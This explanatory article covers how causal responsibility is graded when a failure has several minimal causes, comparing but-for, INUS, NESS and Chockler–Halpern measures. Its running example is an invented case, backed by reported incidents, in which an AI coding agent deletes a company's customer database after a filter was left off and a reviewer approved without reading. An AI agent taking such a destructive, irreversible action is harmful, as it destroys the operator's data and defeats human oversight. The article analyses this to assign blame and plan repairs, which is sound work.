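# Degrees of responsibility when one AI failure has several minimal causes

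## How can one failure have several minimal causes?

Several people or things can share responsibility for one event, equally or unequally. Philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists have developed ways to measure each one's contribution, and some of these measures assign each contributor a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. The measures are most useful, and most disputed, when a failure has more than one complete explanation, meaning that two or more groups of factors were present and each group was enough on its own to cause the failure. AI systems can easily fail in this way because a model's developer, the company that runs it, the vendor of a safety tool and a human reviewer may each have had a chance to stop the same mistake.

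A factor here is any act, omission or condition that was present when the failure happened and could have been different. For example, a command is a factor, and so is a reviewer's failure to read it.

### The deleted database

Suppose a company (the operator) uses an AI coding agent, a language model that can run commands on the company's computers. While tidying up old files, the agent issues a command that deletes the company's customer data. Normally, an automatic filter blocks destructive commands, and a human reviewer can refuse whatever the filter lets through. Neither check stopped this command, because the filter's vendor had left it switched off and the reviewer clicked "approve" without reading. But working checks would not have saved the data either, because the operator had given the agent administrator credentials, and the database runs an administrator's commands whatever the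 outcome of the checks.

The case is invented, but real cases resemble it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season.

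Four letters keep the invented case manageable: m for the model's command, p for the administrator credentials, f for the filter being off, and r for the unread approval. The company loses its data if

m AND (p OR (f AND r)),

and all four factors were present.

This formula is a small structural model, meaning a list of variables with equations that fix how each depends on the others. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces such models with a forest fire. If either lightning or an arsonist's match is enough to start the fire, the equation gives the fire the value 1 when at least one of them has the value 1. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the fire gets the value 1 only when both do. The equations let us work out what would have happened under other conditions. For example, to remove the match, we set it to 0, leave the other equations unchanged and recompute.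 If there was lightning, the forest still burns under the first equation but not under the second.

### The but-for test

The simplest way to look for a cause is to remove one factor at a time and check whether the failure still happens. A factor is a but-for cause if the failure would not have happened without it. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) treats "necessary cause" as a synonym. Here is the test applied to the deleted database.

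| Factor | Who could have done otherwise | What happens if only this factor is absent | The data |
|---|---|---|---|
| m: the model issues the command | developer | there is no command to run | safe |
| p: the agent has administrator credentials | operator | the command meets a filter that is off and a reviewer who approves it | lost |
| f: the filter is off | vendor | the filter blocks the command, and the credentials override the filter | lost |
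| r: the reviewer approves unread | reviewer | the reviewer refuses, and the credentials override the refusal | lost |

Only m passes the test. The operator can correctly point out that the data would have been lost even with ordinary credentials, and the vendor and the reviewer can correctly point out that the credentials made their checks irrelevant. But removing factors one at a time never shows that the company would still have its data if the operator and the vendor had both done their jobs.

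The result also depends on the equation. Suppose that administrator credentials let a command skip the reviewer but not the filter. The equation becomes m AND f AND (p OR r), and the vendor, like the developer, is now the source of a but-for cause. Halpern expects that people who agree on what a cause is may still disagree about which model fits the world, and thinks this is the right thing for them to argue about.

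### Sets that were enough

Instead of single factors, consider sets of them. The four factors form sixteen possible sets, counting the empty one, and five of these are enough to lose the data: {m, p}, {m, p, f}, {m, p, r}, {m, f, r} and all four together. Three of the five carry a passenger. Drop f from {m, p, f}, for instance, and the rest still does the damage. A minimal sufficient set is one with no passengers, so that it stops being enough as soon as any member goes. There are two:

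- {m, p}: the model issued the command, and administrator credentials carried it through.
- {m, f, r}: the model issued the command, no filter blocked it, and the reviewer waved it on.

*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) defines a necessary cause as one that appears in every sufficient cause. The but-for test picked out only the command, m, because it is the only factor in both sets.

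The philosopher J. L. Mackie built an account of causation on sets like these. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts from a house fire that experts trace to a short-circuit. The experts know that a house can catch fire in other ways, such as when someone knocks over a lighted stove. They also know that a short-circuit alone does not burn a house down, because the fire also needs flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. On Mackie's reading, they mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was enough for the fire, although another set could also have caused it. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition.

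The administrator credentials fit the description. They delete nothing by themselves, {m, p} is not enough without them, the data could have been deleted another way, and {m, p} was enough. The same reasoning applies to f and r in {m, f, r}. Mackie explicitly allows a factor that is in both sets, as m is, to count, and gives an example from cricket. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman is injured. He cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, and his injury led to both.

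So all four factors are INUS conditions, but they may not all be causes. In the 1965 paper, Mackie adds that someone who says "A caused P" usually also claims that no sufficient set without A was present. The credentials fail this requirement because {m, f, r} was present without them, and f and r fail it because {m, p} was present. Only m meets it, which matches the result of the but-for test. Mackie observes that when two bullets strike a man's heart together, people hesitate to say of either one that it caused his death, but he leaves anyone free to adopt a rule on which both count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) states Mackie's theory without the extra requirement, so an INUS condition is a cause if the rest of its set is present. All four factors then qualify, as they also do on the NESS test that legal scholars use.

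Any such list also depends on what its maker takes for granted. Presumably the company also had no usable backup. Mackie calls the background that an inquiry holds fixed the causal field. He thinks it is largely arbitrary whether a feature goes into the field or onto the list of conditions, as long as it does not go into both. If the missing backup goes on the list, it belongs to both minimal sufficient sets, which makes it a second but-for cause. In the example, it stays in the background.

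### Sets that would have prevented it

Someone who wants to stop the next deletion needs a different list: the sets of factors whose joint absence would have saved the data. A minimal preventing set is one of these with no member to spare. There are three:

- {m}: without the command, nothing else matters.
- {p, f}: with ordinary credentials and a working filter, the filter blocks the command.
- {p, r}: with ordinary credentials and an attentive reviewer, the reviewer refuses it.

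The set {f, r} is not on the list because repairing both checks while leaving the administrator credentials in place would not have changed the outcome.

Each of the two lists determines the other. Every preventing set must share at least one member with every sufficient set. Suppose some preventing set shared no member with {m, f, r}. Removing that preventing set would leave m, f and r in place, and they would still delete the data, so the set would not have prevented the deletion. Conversely, removing at least one member of every minimal sufficient set prevents the deletion, because no complete sufficient set remains.

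A hitting set of a list of sets shares at least one member with each set on the list, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it does the same. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, used this idea to relate two kinds of explanation for a machine-learning model's prediction, building on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis from the 1980s. A "Why?" explanation is a minimal set of input features that is enough to guarantee the prediction, and a "Why Not?" explanation is a minimal set whose change can alter it. They proved that the explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the other kind. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if its third input is 1, or if its first and second inputs are both 1. For the input (1, 0, 0) it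 outputs 0. The only minimal sufficient set consists of inputs two and three, because the output stays 0 as long as both are 0. This set has two minimal hitting sets, input two alone and input three alone, and changing either input on its own flips the output.

For the deleted database, start from the sufficient sets {m, p} and {m, f, r}, and pick one member from each in every possible way. There are six ways:

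- m from both gives {m}.
- m with f, m with r, and p with m give {m, f}, {m, r} and {m, p}. All of these contain {m}, which is enough alone, so they drop out.
- p with f gives {p, f}.
- p with r gives {p, r}.

The three minimal preventing sets are {m}, {p, f} and {p, r}. We can recover the minimal causes by picking one member from each. The first pick has to be m. Picking p from both of the others gives {m, p}, and picking f and r gives {m, f, r}. The two mixed picks give {m, p, r} and {m, p, f}, which are not minimal because they contain {m, p}. An investigator who has either complete list can therefore work out the other without going back to the logs.

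All this assumes that adding a factor never undoes the failure. Engineers make the same assumption when they draw a standard fault tree, a diagram that breaks a system's failure down into component failures joined by AND and OR. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, call such a tree coherent, meaning that a failed system stays failed when more of its components fail. If a factor helped cause the deletion in one combination and blocked it in another, both kinds of set would need more careful definitions.

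The same elements also always appear in both lists. According to a result in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some minimal set of one kind exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of the other. Here both lists contain only m, p, f and r, grouped differently.

### One name for two kinds of set

Authors use "minimal cause" for both kinds. Caltais and colleagues use it for a minimal sufficient set, which engineers call a minimal cut set. Their example is Utrecht's "fish doorbell", an underwater camera at a canal lock that lets the public ring for the lock to open when fish are waiting. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the lock operator both fail to act, so the failure has the form p OR (f AND r). If all three fail, the minimal cut sets are the power failure alone, and the public's and the operator's failures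 together.

The same paper then applies Halpern's modified definition of "actual cause" and proves that the actual causes in a fault tree are the minimal preventing sets. For the lock, one such set is the power failure and the public's failure, and the other is the power failure and the operator's failure. Du and Chen (2026) also start from the modified definition in *Audita*, a proposed auditing system for groups of AI agents, but they use "minimal cause" to mean a minimal set of factors whose change would have averted the outcome. The phrase therefore has opposite meanings in the two papers, which are from the same year.

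Confusing the two senses leads to serious mistakes. An engineer who hears that {m, p} is a minimal cause, and takes this in the preventing sense, will conclude that the repair must cover both the model and the credentials. Stopping the command would have been enough, and if only the credentials had been changed, the deletion would still have happened. Someone who takes {p, f} in the sufficient sense will believe that loose credentials and a broken filter are enough to get a database deleted, even without a command.

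### Overdetermination and preemption

A failure is overdetermined when more than one sufficient set was present, so some or all of the factors fail the but-for test. Mackie discusses a case in which lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into the same spot. The deleted database is a partial case, because its two sufficient sets share m.

In preemption, by contrast, one factor produces the outcome before another, which would have produced it, takes effect. In an example Mackie borrows from the philosopher Michael Scriven, a man's condition at four o'clock guarantees a stroke at 4.55 and death at 5.00, but an unrelated heart attack at 4.50 kills him instead. For AI agents, Du and Chen describe a preempted command as one whose effect never arrived.

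The credentials and the reviewer's approval were both in force when the deletion command reached the database, so neither route came first. If the approval had arrived a minute after the data was gone, the credentials would have preempted it. But the formula doesn't include time, so if the late approval still counted as present, the lists of sets would be the same. An investigator has to get the order of events from the logs.

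### What the lists leave open

Du and Chen name some of the people who want to know who was responsible after an accident: an operator deciding what to fix, an insurer pricing the loss, a regulator demanding an explanation, and a vendor whose component has been blamed. None of them could answer that question from complete lists of sets alone, because three choices remain.

One question is what to repair, and each minimal preventing set is a candidate. The smallest is {m}, but repairing it depends on the developer ensuring that the model never issues such a command again. Repairing {p, f} or {p, r} requires two parties to act, but either repair works even if the model repeats its mistake.

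Another question is who should answer for the loss. The developer's model (m) is in every explanation. The set {m, p} adds the operator, while {m, f, r} adds the vendor and the reviewer, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either set.

Overseers can also miss needed fixes if they stop at one minimal cause. An investigator who finds {m, p} first has a complete explanation of the failure and could reasonably end the investigation. The operator would then tighten the credentials, but the filter would still be off and the reviewer would still be approving commands without reading them. The next time the model issued the same command, the data would be lost again.

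## How does the Chockler–Halpern measure grade a cause?

The but-for test identifies one cause of the deletion, the model's command, and the NESS test identifies four. Both tests give only a yes or a no, so neither can show that the command mattered more than the filter. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) replace that answer with a number, and their first example is an election.

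Chockler and Halpern grade a voter's responsibility for an election result by counting how many other votes would have to change before that voter became decisive, meaning that a change in this one vote would change the result. If that number is k, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6 votes to 5. Any of the six winning voters could have changed the result by voting the other way, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If Mr. B wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. Each voter scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch first to bring the count to 6–5. At 1001–0 the score is 1/501.

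Deciding which changes to allow is hard, because almost anything can become decisive if everything else is free to change. For this, the measure uses a definition of "actual cause" by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The definition has an original version (2001), an updated one (2005) and a modified one (2015), and some scores depend on which version is used.

### The original definition

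The definition works inside a structural model and divides the model's variables into two kinds. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and form the fixed background. Endogenous variables get their values from the equations, and only these can be causes. A factor X with actual value x is a cause of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

- AC1: X had the value x, and the outcome happened.
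- AC2(a): There is a group W of other endogenous variables, a setting w′ for them and a different value x′ for X, such that setting W to w′ and X to x′ removes the outcome.
- AC2(b): Setting W to w′ while X keeps its actual value leaves the outcome in place. The outcome must also stay in place if we return any of the variables outside W to their actual values.
- AC3: No smaller part of the candidate cause meets the other conditions.

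AC3 strips out padding, so that "she threw a rock and sneezed" does not count as a cause of a broken bottle.

The administrator credentials (p) satisfy AC1 because they were present and the company lost its data. For AC2(a), W is the filter, switched on. If the operator had then given the agent ordinary credentials, the filter would have stopped the command. For AC2(b), the filter stays on and the administrator credentials are restored, and the data is lost again. AC3 holds because a single factor has no smaller part to test. The credentials are therefore a cause, although they fail the but-for test.

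The second half of AC2(b) deals with preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. In a simple model, where the bottle shatters if either of them throws, the two throws are indistinguishable, so both count as causes. A better model adds a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and another for whether Billy's does, where Billy's hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw satisfies AC2(a). But AC2(b) lets us return "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value, which is no. With Suzy not throwing and Billy's rock not hitting, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so his throw fails AC2(b) and is not a cause, while Suzy's throw passes.

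### The modified definition

The original version counts some events as causes when it shouldn't. In an example by Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires the other gun. A's loading had nothing to do with the death, but it counts as a cause because the prisoner's life would have depended on A if B had fired and C had not. That scenario takes two changes, so A would score 1/3. The updated version requires the outcome to still occur even if we make only some of the changes to W. If we stop C from firing and B still does not shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

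Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes another oddity, which Livengood had pointed out. Suppose a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate on the ballot gets no votes. Both the original and updated versions of the definition make the two opposing voters causes of the victory. If eight of the winner's supporters had chosen the third candidate, the count would have been 9–2–8, and either opponent could have forced a tie by switching to the third candidate too. Because eight other votes must change first, each opponent scores 1/9. Each of the winner's supporters scores only slightly more, 1/8, because seven others must switch to the runner-up before that supporter's vote becomes decisive.

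The modified version changes AC2 so that we can change the candidate cause but can hold other variables only at their actual values. X, which can now be a group of variables, meets the condition if changing X while holding some set of variables W at their actual values removes the outcome. AC2(b) becomes unnecessary, since the outcome did happen when every variable had its actual value. Suzy's throw meets the condition because the bottle survives if we take away her throw and hold "Billy's rock hits" at no. Billy's throw does not, because taking it away never saves the bottle, whatever else we hold at its actual value. The modified version also gives the right answers for the prisoner's case and the 17–2 vote.

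The stricter rule changes what counts as a cause when a failure is overdetermined. In the forest fire where lightning or a match would have been enough, the lightning is no longer a cause by itself, because showing that it mattered would require changing the match too. The cause is now the lightning and the match together, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". For the deleted database, the causes are now the three minimal preventing sets, {m}, {p, f} and {p, r}. Halpern proved that every part of a cause in the modified sense is a cause in the original sense, so the modified version can remove factors from the list but never add any.

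### From causes to scores

Under the original definition, a factor that is not a cause scores 0. A cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W whose values have to change from the actual ones. Variables in W that keep their actual values do not count toward k.

Halpern's later version of the measure, for the modified definition, also counts the variables that we have to hold fixed, which make up the cause's witness. The score is 1 divided by the total number of variables in the cause and its witness. If a factor is part of several causes, we use the smallest total.

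| Case | Factor | Original definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | each voter | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 6–5 vote | each winning voter | 1 | 1 |
| Forest fire, either source enough | lightning, match | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Forest fire, both sources needed | lightning, match | 1 each | 1 each |
| Rocks, simple model | Suzy, Billy | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Rocks, model with hits | Suzy | 1 | 1/2 |
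| Rocks, model with hits | Billy | 0 | 0 |
| Deleted database | command (m) | 1 | 1 |
| Deleted database | credentials (p), filter (f), approval (r) | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The command is already decisive for the deletion. The credentials become decisive after one change, to either the filter or the reviewer. The filter and the approval each become decisive after one change, to the operator's credentials. Under the modified definition, the same numbers come from the sizes of the causes, which are one for {m} and two each for {p, f} and {p, r}.

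The two definitions disagree only about Suzy. Under the original one, holding "Billy's rock hits" at no doesn't count as a change, and the outcome then depends on her throw. Chockler and Halpern were uneasy about this, since it means imagining that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. If a modeler rules that scenario out, we have to stop Billy's throw instead, and Suzy's degree of responsibility drops to 1/2.

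The scores for the deletion would change if the approval had arrived after the data was gone. An investigator would then add variables that record which route carried the command, as in the better rock model. The filter and the approval would fall to 0, like Billy's throw. The credentials would get Suzy's score, which is 1 or 1/2 depending on the version. The command would stay at 1.

### Only the smallest route counts

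The score is easier to compute for failures like the deletion, where each factor can change independently of the others and removing one never makes things worse. A factor's score is then 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal preventing set that contains it. This works because, if a factor becomes decisive once we remove k others, removing all k + 1 prevents the failure but removing only the k others does not.

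The calculation uses only that smallest set. The credentials are in two preventing sets, and the filter and the approval are in one each, yet all three score 1/2. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which analyzes the measure for groups of decision-makers, objects that it ignores how many causes an agent takes part in, which is evidence of the agent's power over the outcome. Measures that count every minimal cause were a response to gaps of this kind.

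Adding another route to the deletion can lower a factor's score, but adding a lapse to an existing route does not. If the vendor had supplied a second filter, also switched off, the route through the checks would have needed one more lapse. No existing score would change, and the second filter would also score 1/2. Suppose instead that the operator had also left a database password in a configuration file, and that the agent could have used it to get around the checks. Preventing the deletion without changing the command would then take three repairs: the credentials, the password, and either the filter or the reviewer. All four of these factors would score 1/3, so the operator's additional mistake would lower the score of the first one.

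The scores also have no fixed total, so they can't be read as shares of responsibility. In the original story they add up to 2½. The winning voters' scores add up to 6 in a 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in an 11–0 vote. An insurer who wanted to split a bill would have to rescale the scores first, and nothing in the measure justifies doing so. A lone voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each winning voter at 100–99, although someone in the larger group might reasonably feel less responsible. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

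Engineers can use the measure to check a system for redundancy. If the outcome is that the system works, a component that scores 1 is a single point of failure. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a program that must satisfy a certain condition at some point and does so in three of its states. Each state scores 1/3, because the condition could fail in any two of them and the program would still meet its specification.

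### How far a score depends on the model

A voter in the same 11–0 election can score 1/6 or 1/2, depending on how the votes are modeled. The score is 1/6 when each voter has a separate variable. Chockler and Halpern also consider a model with one variable for the first voter and a single variable for the other ten. Changing the ten voters' shared variable counts as one change, however many votes it moves, so the first voter scores 1/2. Someone modeling the deletion could likewise merge the operator's credentials and the stray password into one variable called "the operator's access settings", which would raise the scores of 1/3 back to 1/2.

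The score also depends on which values a variable could have taken. Halpern imagines two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and both back Mr. B. If they can't split their blocks, the larger voter decides the election alone and scores 1, while the smaller one scores 0. If they can split them, the smaller voter scores 1/2, because a 4–4 split of the larger block would make the smaller voter decisive. The smaller voter would still score 1/2 with a single vote alongside a block of 1,000.

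A pollution case has the same structure. One defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause the injury. If the first could only have discharged 15 units or none, the second never makes a difference and scores 0. If the first could have discharged 5 units, the second's 13 would then have been necessary for the injury, and the second scores 1/2. The second defendant's responsibility depends on what other amounts the first one's equipment could have discharged, even though the first actually discharged 15 units.

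The modified definition gives the second defendant 0 in either case. The first defendant's discharge is a but-for cause, so AC3 rules out any larger cause that contains it, and the second discharge is not a cause on its own. In a similar case from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies score 1. If it takes 50, both score 1/2. If it takes 80, only A is a cause on the modified definition, although B would typically be considered a contributing cause in law. Halpern suggests handling this with the degree of blame, which accounts for what B could have known about A's dumping.

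*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) includes a variation on the polluting factories example. Three factories must each dump their waste into either Lake B or Lake C, and two loads are enough to kill a lake's fish. Factories F1 and F2 both choose Lake B. Each scores 1, because either could have saved Lake B's fish by choosing differently. This score takes the other factories' actual choices as given. Before those choices were made, F1 could not have guaranteed that no fish would die, because F2 and F3 could both have chosen Lake C.

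An extra variable can change a score even if it describes nothing new in the world. In the forest fire example, either the match or the lightning was enough to start the fire. A modeler could add a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning", which is false because there was lightning. Under all three versions of the definition, the lightning is then a cause and the match is not, so the match's score falls from 1/2 to 0. Halpern defends this result on the grounds that a modeler who includes only that variable has chosen to care about how the fire started only so far as lightning was involved.

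The choice of what to treat as background can affect the scores most. Background factors are exogenous variables, which cannot be causes, so they get no score. That is usually sensible for the oxygen in a forest fire. Halpern also describes a patient who stays sick because the assigned doctor forgets the treatment. If the model has variables for the hospital's 99 other doctors, each one's inaction scores 1, because any of them could also have cured the patient.

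If the investigator of the deletion treats the administrator credentials as a fixed fact about how the company works, the loss of the data depends only on the command, and the vendor's and reviewer's degrees of responsibility fall from 1/2 to 0. If the investigator treats the idle filter and the careless reviewer as fixed, the operator's degree falls to 0. Each party therefore has an incentive to argue that the others' conduct should be treated as fixed.

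Halpern offers a partial remedy, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. The modeler ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and a change counts only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as the real one. Doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to someone else, so the 99 others no longer count as causes. The rule changes nothing for the deletion, because ordinary credentials, a working filter and an attentive reviewer are all more normal than what happened. Halpern admits that the ranking gives the modeler enough freedom to make any claim about causes false, but he expects facts about frequency, morality and convention to limit that freedom. BSPS's *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of the same name, is more doubtful, arguing that a formula that works smoothly for machines can clash with intuition in law and everyday life, where judgments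 vary with how people describe the events.

### Variants of the formula

Halpern calls the formula naive and suggests several alternatives. One, from Denis Hilton, is 1/2^k, which halves the score with each further change. A voter in an 11–0 vote would then score 1/32 instead of 1/6. The scores for the deletion would stay the same, since no factor there needs more than one change.

Chockler and Halpern also propose weighting the variables, so that a factor's score is its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weights of the variables that have to change. Their example is a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a score of 1/2 and suggest that weights could assign more to the heavier load. This appears to be a slip. The porch would have held if either load had been missing, so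 both people are but-for causes and score 1. Weights cannot separate them either, because nothing has to change before each load is decisive, and any weight divided by itself is 1. The proposal would work if the porch could bear only 99 pounds, because either load would then be enough to collapse it, and the scores would be 9/10 and 1/10.

Halpern later gives a different weighted formula, 1/(1 + w), where w is the total weight of the variables that have to change. If the weights are numbers of votes, a voter with 3 votes scores 1/9 when the other voter has 8 and can split them, whereas the 2004 formula gives 3/11. Halpern also doubts that weights capture every intuition. If voters with 8 and 3 votes together beat a third with 10, many people would hold both winning voters fully responsible despite their different numbers of votes.

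Another option, which needs no weights, is to count how many of the possible changes would make a factor decisive. The voter with 8 votes could have cast them in eight other ways, and three of these (splits of 3–5, 4–4 and 5–3) would make the voter with 3 votes decisive, for a score of 3/8. Halpern did not explore this variant further, though there is some experimental evidence that people consider the number of ways a factor could become decisive when they judge responsibility. In the deletion case, this method would probably rank the credentials above the filter and the approval, because either of two repairs would make the credentials decisive, while only one repair would make each of the others decisive.

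### How hard it is to compute

Anyone can check the deletion by hand, because four factors have only sixteen combinations. Forty factors have about a trillion.

A program can find the score by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With n variables there are at most about n possible scores (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), so the program can ask whether the score is at least some middle value, discard half of the range and repeat. For a thousand variables this takes about ten questions, but each one can be hard to answer. Chockler and Halpern's companion paper with Orna Kupferman, *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, shows that when every variable has two values, these questions are as hard as any in NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but can be very slow to find. Computing the score in these models is FP^NP[log n]-complete, which means that it takes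 a logarithmic number of NP questions and that no problem of this type is harder.

Chockler and Halpern proved that when variables can have more than two values, each question moves up to a harder complexity class, Σ₂ᴾ, where even checking a proposed solution can be hard. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) reached the same result for single-variable causes under the updated definition. Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single factor is a cause is only NP-complete, even when variables have many values.

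These results describe the worst case, and the companion paper identifies several special cases that are practical to solve. A formula in which each factor appears only once, like the one for the deletion, is easy. The count starts at 1 at the factor being graded and is updated outward through the formula. Each AND adds nothing, and each OR adds the smallest number of removals that would disable the other branches. For the filter, the count stays at 1 at the AND with the approval. It rises to 2 at the OR, because the credentials must be removed to disable the other branch, and stays at 2 at the final AND with the command, so the score is 1/2. A fault tree with thousands of components takes only a little longer if no component appears in more than one branch.

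## How do measures based on the NESS test count causes?

Measures based on the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test count the sufficient sets in which a factor is necessary. A factor passes the test if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. The Chockler–Halpern score instead depends on only the smallest preventing set that contains the factor.

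### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the idea behind the NESS test to John Stuart Mill, who in 1843 described a cause as a whole set of conditions that a law of nature connects with an effect. Mill assumed that only one such set would be complete in any particular case, so overdetermination did not come up. The legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré did face overdetermination, and in 1959 they were the first to use the test to decide whether a particular condition had caused a particular event. Mackie, who often gets the credit, wrote later and knew their work. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the test in detail from 1985 on. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, criticize Wright's theory but call it the most successful and influential recent work in its area.

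Wright and Puppe distinguish three ways in which a condition can be necessary. It is strictly necessary if the effect never happens without it. It is strongly necessary if the effect would not have happened without it on this occasion, which is the but-for test. It is weakly necessary if some set of actual conditions was enough for the effect with it but not without it. The NESS test requires only weak necessity, and the administrator credentials are necessary only in this weak sense.

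Wright and Puppe also distrust questions about what would have happened otherwise. If a driver had not been going ten miles over the limit, he might have driven a little slower, or he might have been playing golf. The deletion raises the same problem. If the operator had not given the agent administrator credentials, it might have given the agent ordinary ones, and the data would still have been lost, or read-only access, which would have kept the data safe. Wright and Puppe prefer to ask how the conditions that were actually present produced the result.

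### Three walkers and a tree trunk

*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) illustrates the NESS test with three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Two people could lift the trunk, but all three do. On the but-for test, no walker's lifting caused the rescue, since the other two would have managed without it. The NESS test counts each walker's lifting as a cause, because any two walkers form a sufficient set that needs both its members, and each walker belongs to two such sets.

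The test has two versions:

- **Weak:** a factor is a cause if some sufficient set of actual conditions needs it. The set may also contain passengers.
- **Strong:** a factor is a cause if it belongs to a sufficient set that needs every one of its members, which makes it a minimal sufficient set.

The two versions always agree on whether a factor is a cause, because we can drop the unneeded members of a set and keep the factor that it needs. They can differ only when we count sets.

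### From a yes or no to a share

The NESS test does not rank the members of a single sufficient set. Braham and van Hees imagine a committee whose five members hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass a proposal. The first two vote in favor and the others against. The first member has more votes than the second, but the proposal needs both to pass, so neither is more of a cause than the other.

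Braham and van Hees say that a factor makes a specific contribution to an outcome when it belongs to a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it. Each specific contribution is all-or-nothing, but a factor can make several to the same outcome. Its degree of causal contribution is its share of the specific contributions that all the factors make. These shares therefore add up to 1, unlike Chockler–Halpern scores, which generally do not.

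For the deleted database, the weak version uses all five sufficient sets.

| Sufficient set | Members that it needs |
|---|---|
| {m, p} | m, p |
| {m, p, f} | m, p |
| {m, p, r} | m, p |
| {m, f, r} | m, f, r |
| {m, p, f, r} | m |

That gives ten specific contributions: five from the command, three from the credentials, and one each from the filter and the approval. The strong version uses only the minimal sets, {m, p} and {m, f, r}, which give five contributions, two from the command and one from each of the other factors.

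| Factor | Chockler–Halpern score | Weak NESS share | Strong NESS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| command (m) | 1 | 5/10 | 2/5 |
| credentials (p) | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/5 |
| filter off (f) | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| unread approval (r) | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/5 |

Only the weak version ranks the credentials above the two failed checks. For the tree trunk, both versions give each walker 1/3.

The result can depend on whether we count parties or acts. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would kill all the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. Firm 1 then takes over Firm 3's business and dumps both toxins. If we count firms, the two remaining firms get 1/2 each, although the same three toxins still enter the river. Braham and van Hees therefore count acts and add up each firm's total, which gives 2/3 for Firm 1 and 1/3 for Firm 2. By the same rule, a company that had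 been both operator and vendor in the deletion would have a weak share of 4/10.

They treat amounts in a similar way, by cutting them into equal units. If one firm dumps 2 liters, another dumps half a liter, and 1 liter is enough to kill the fish, there are five half-liter units, and any two of them are enough. The units are interchangeable, so each gets 1/5, and the firms get 4/5 and 1/5. Each firm's share therefore equals its proportion of the total, wherever the threshold lies. The two defendants who discharged 15 and 13 units of effluent would get 15/28 and 13/28. The second defendant's Chockler–Halpern score was either 0 or 1/2, depending on what the first defendant's equipment could have done.

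### Why count sets with passengers?

Lawyers and philosophers usually use the strong version. Braham and van Hees prefer the weak one because of the shares the strong one gives in another committee example. This committee adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of members 2 to 5 do. In the example, all five vote in favor. Member 1 belongs to only one minimal sufficient set, which contains no one else. Each of the others belongs to three, because three of the four possible trios include that member. The strong version therefore gives member 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, so the member who could have passed the proposal alone gets the smallest share.

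The weak version reverses the order. Member 1 is necessary in every sufficient set that contains it and at most two of the others, and there are eleven such sets. Each of the others is necessary only in trios without member 1, so each still has three sets. The shares become 11/23 for member 1 and 3/23 for each of the others.

Braham and van Hees argue that member 1 deserves the larger share because member 1 can do anything the others can, and can do it alone. This is a good reason to distrust the strong version, but it concerns what member 1 had the power to do, while the measure is supposed to describe what each act contributed on one occasion. The two versions in fact match two existing indices of voting power, the normalized Penrose–Banzhaf index (weak) and Holler's Public Good Index (strong).

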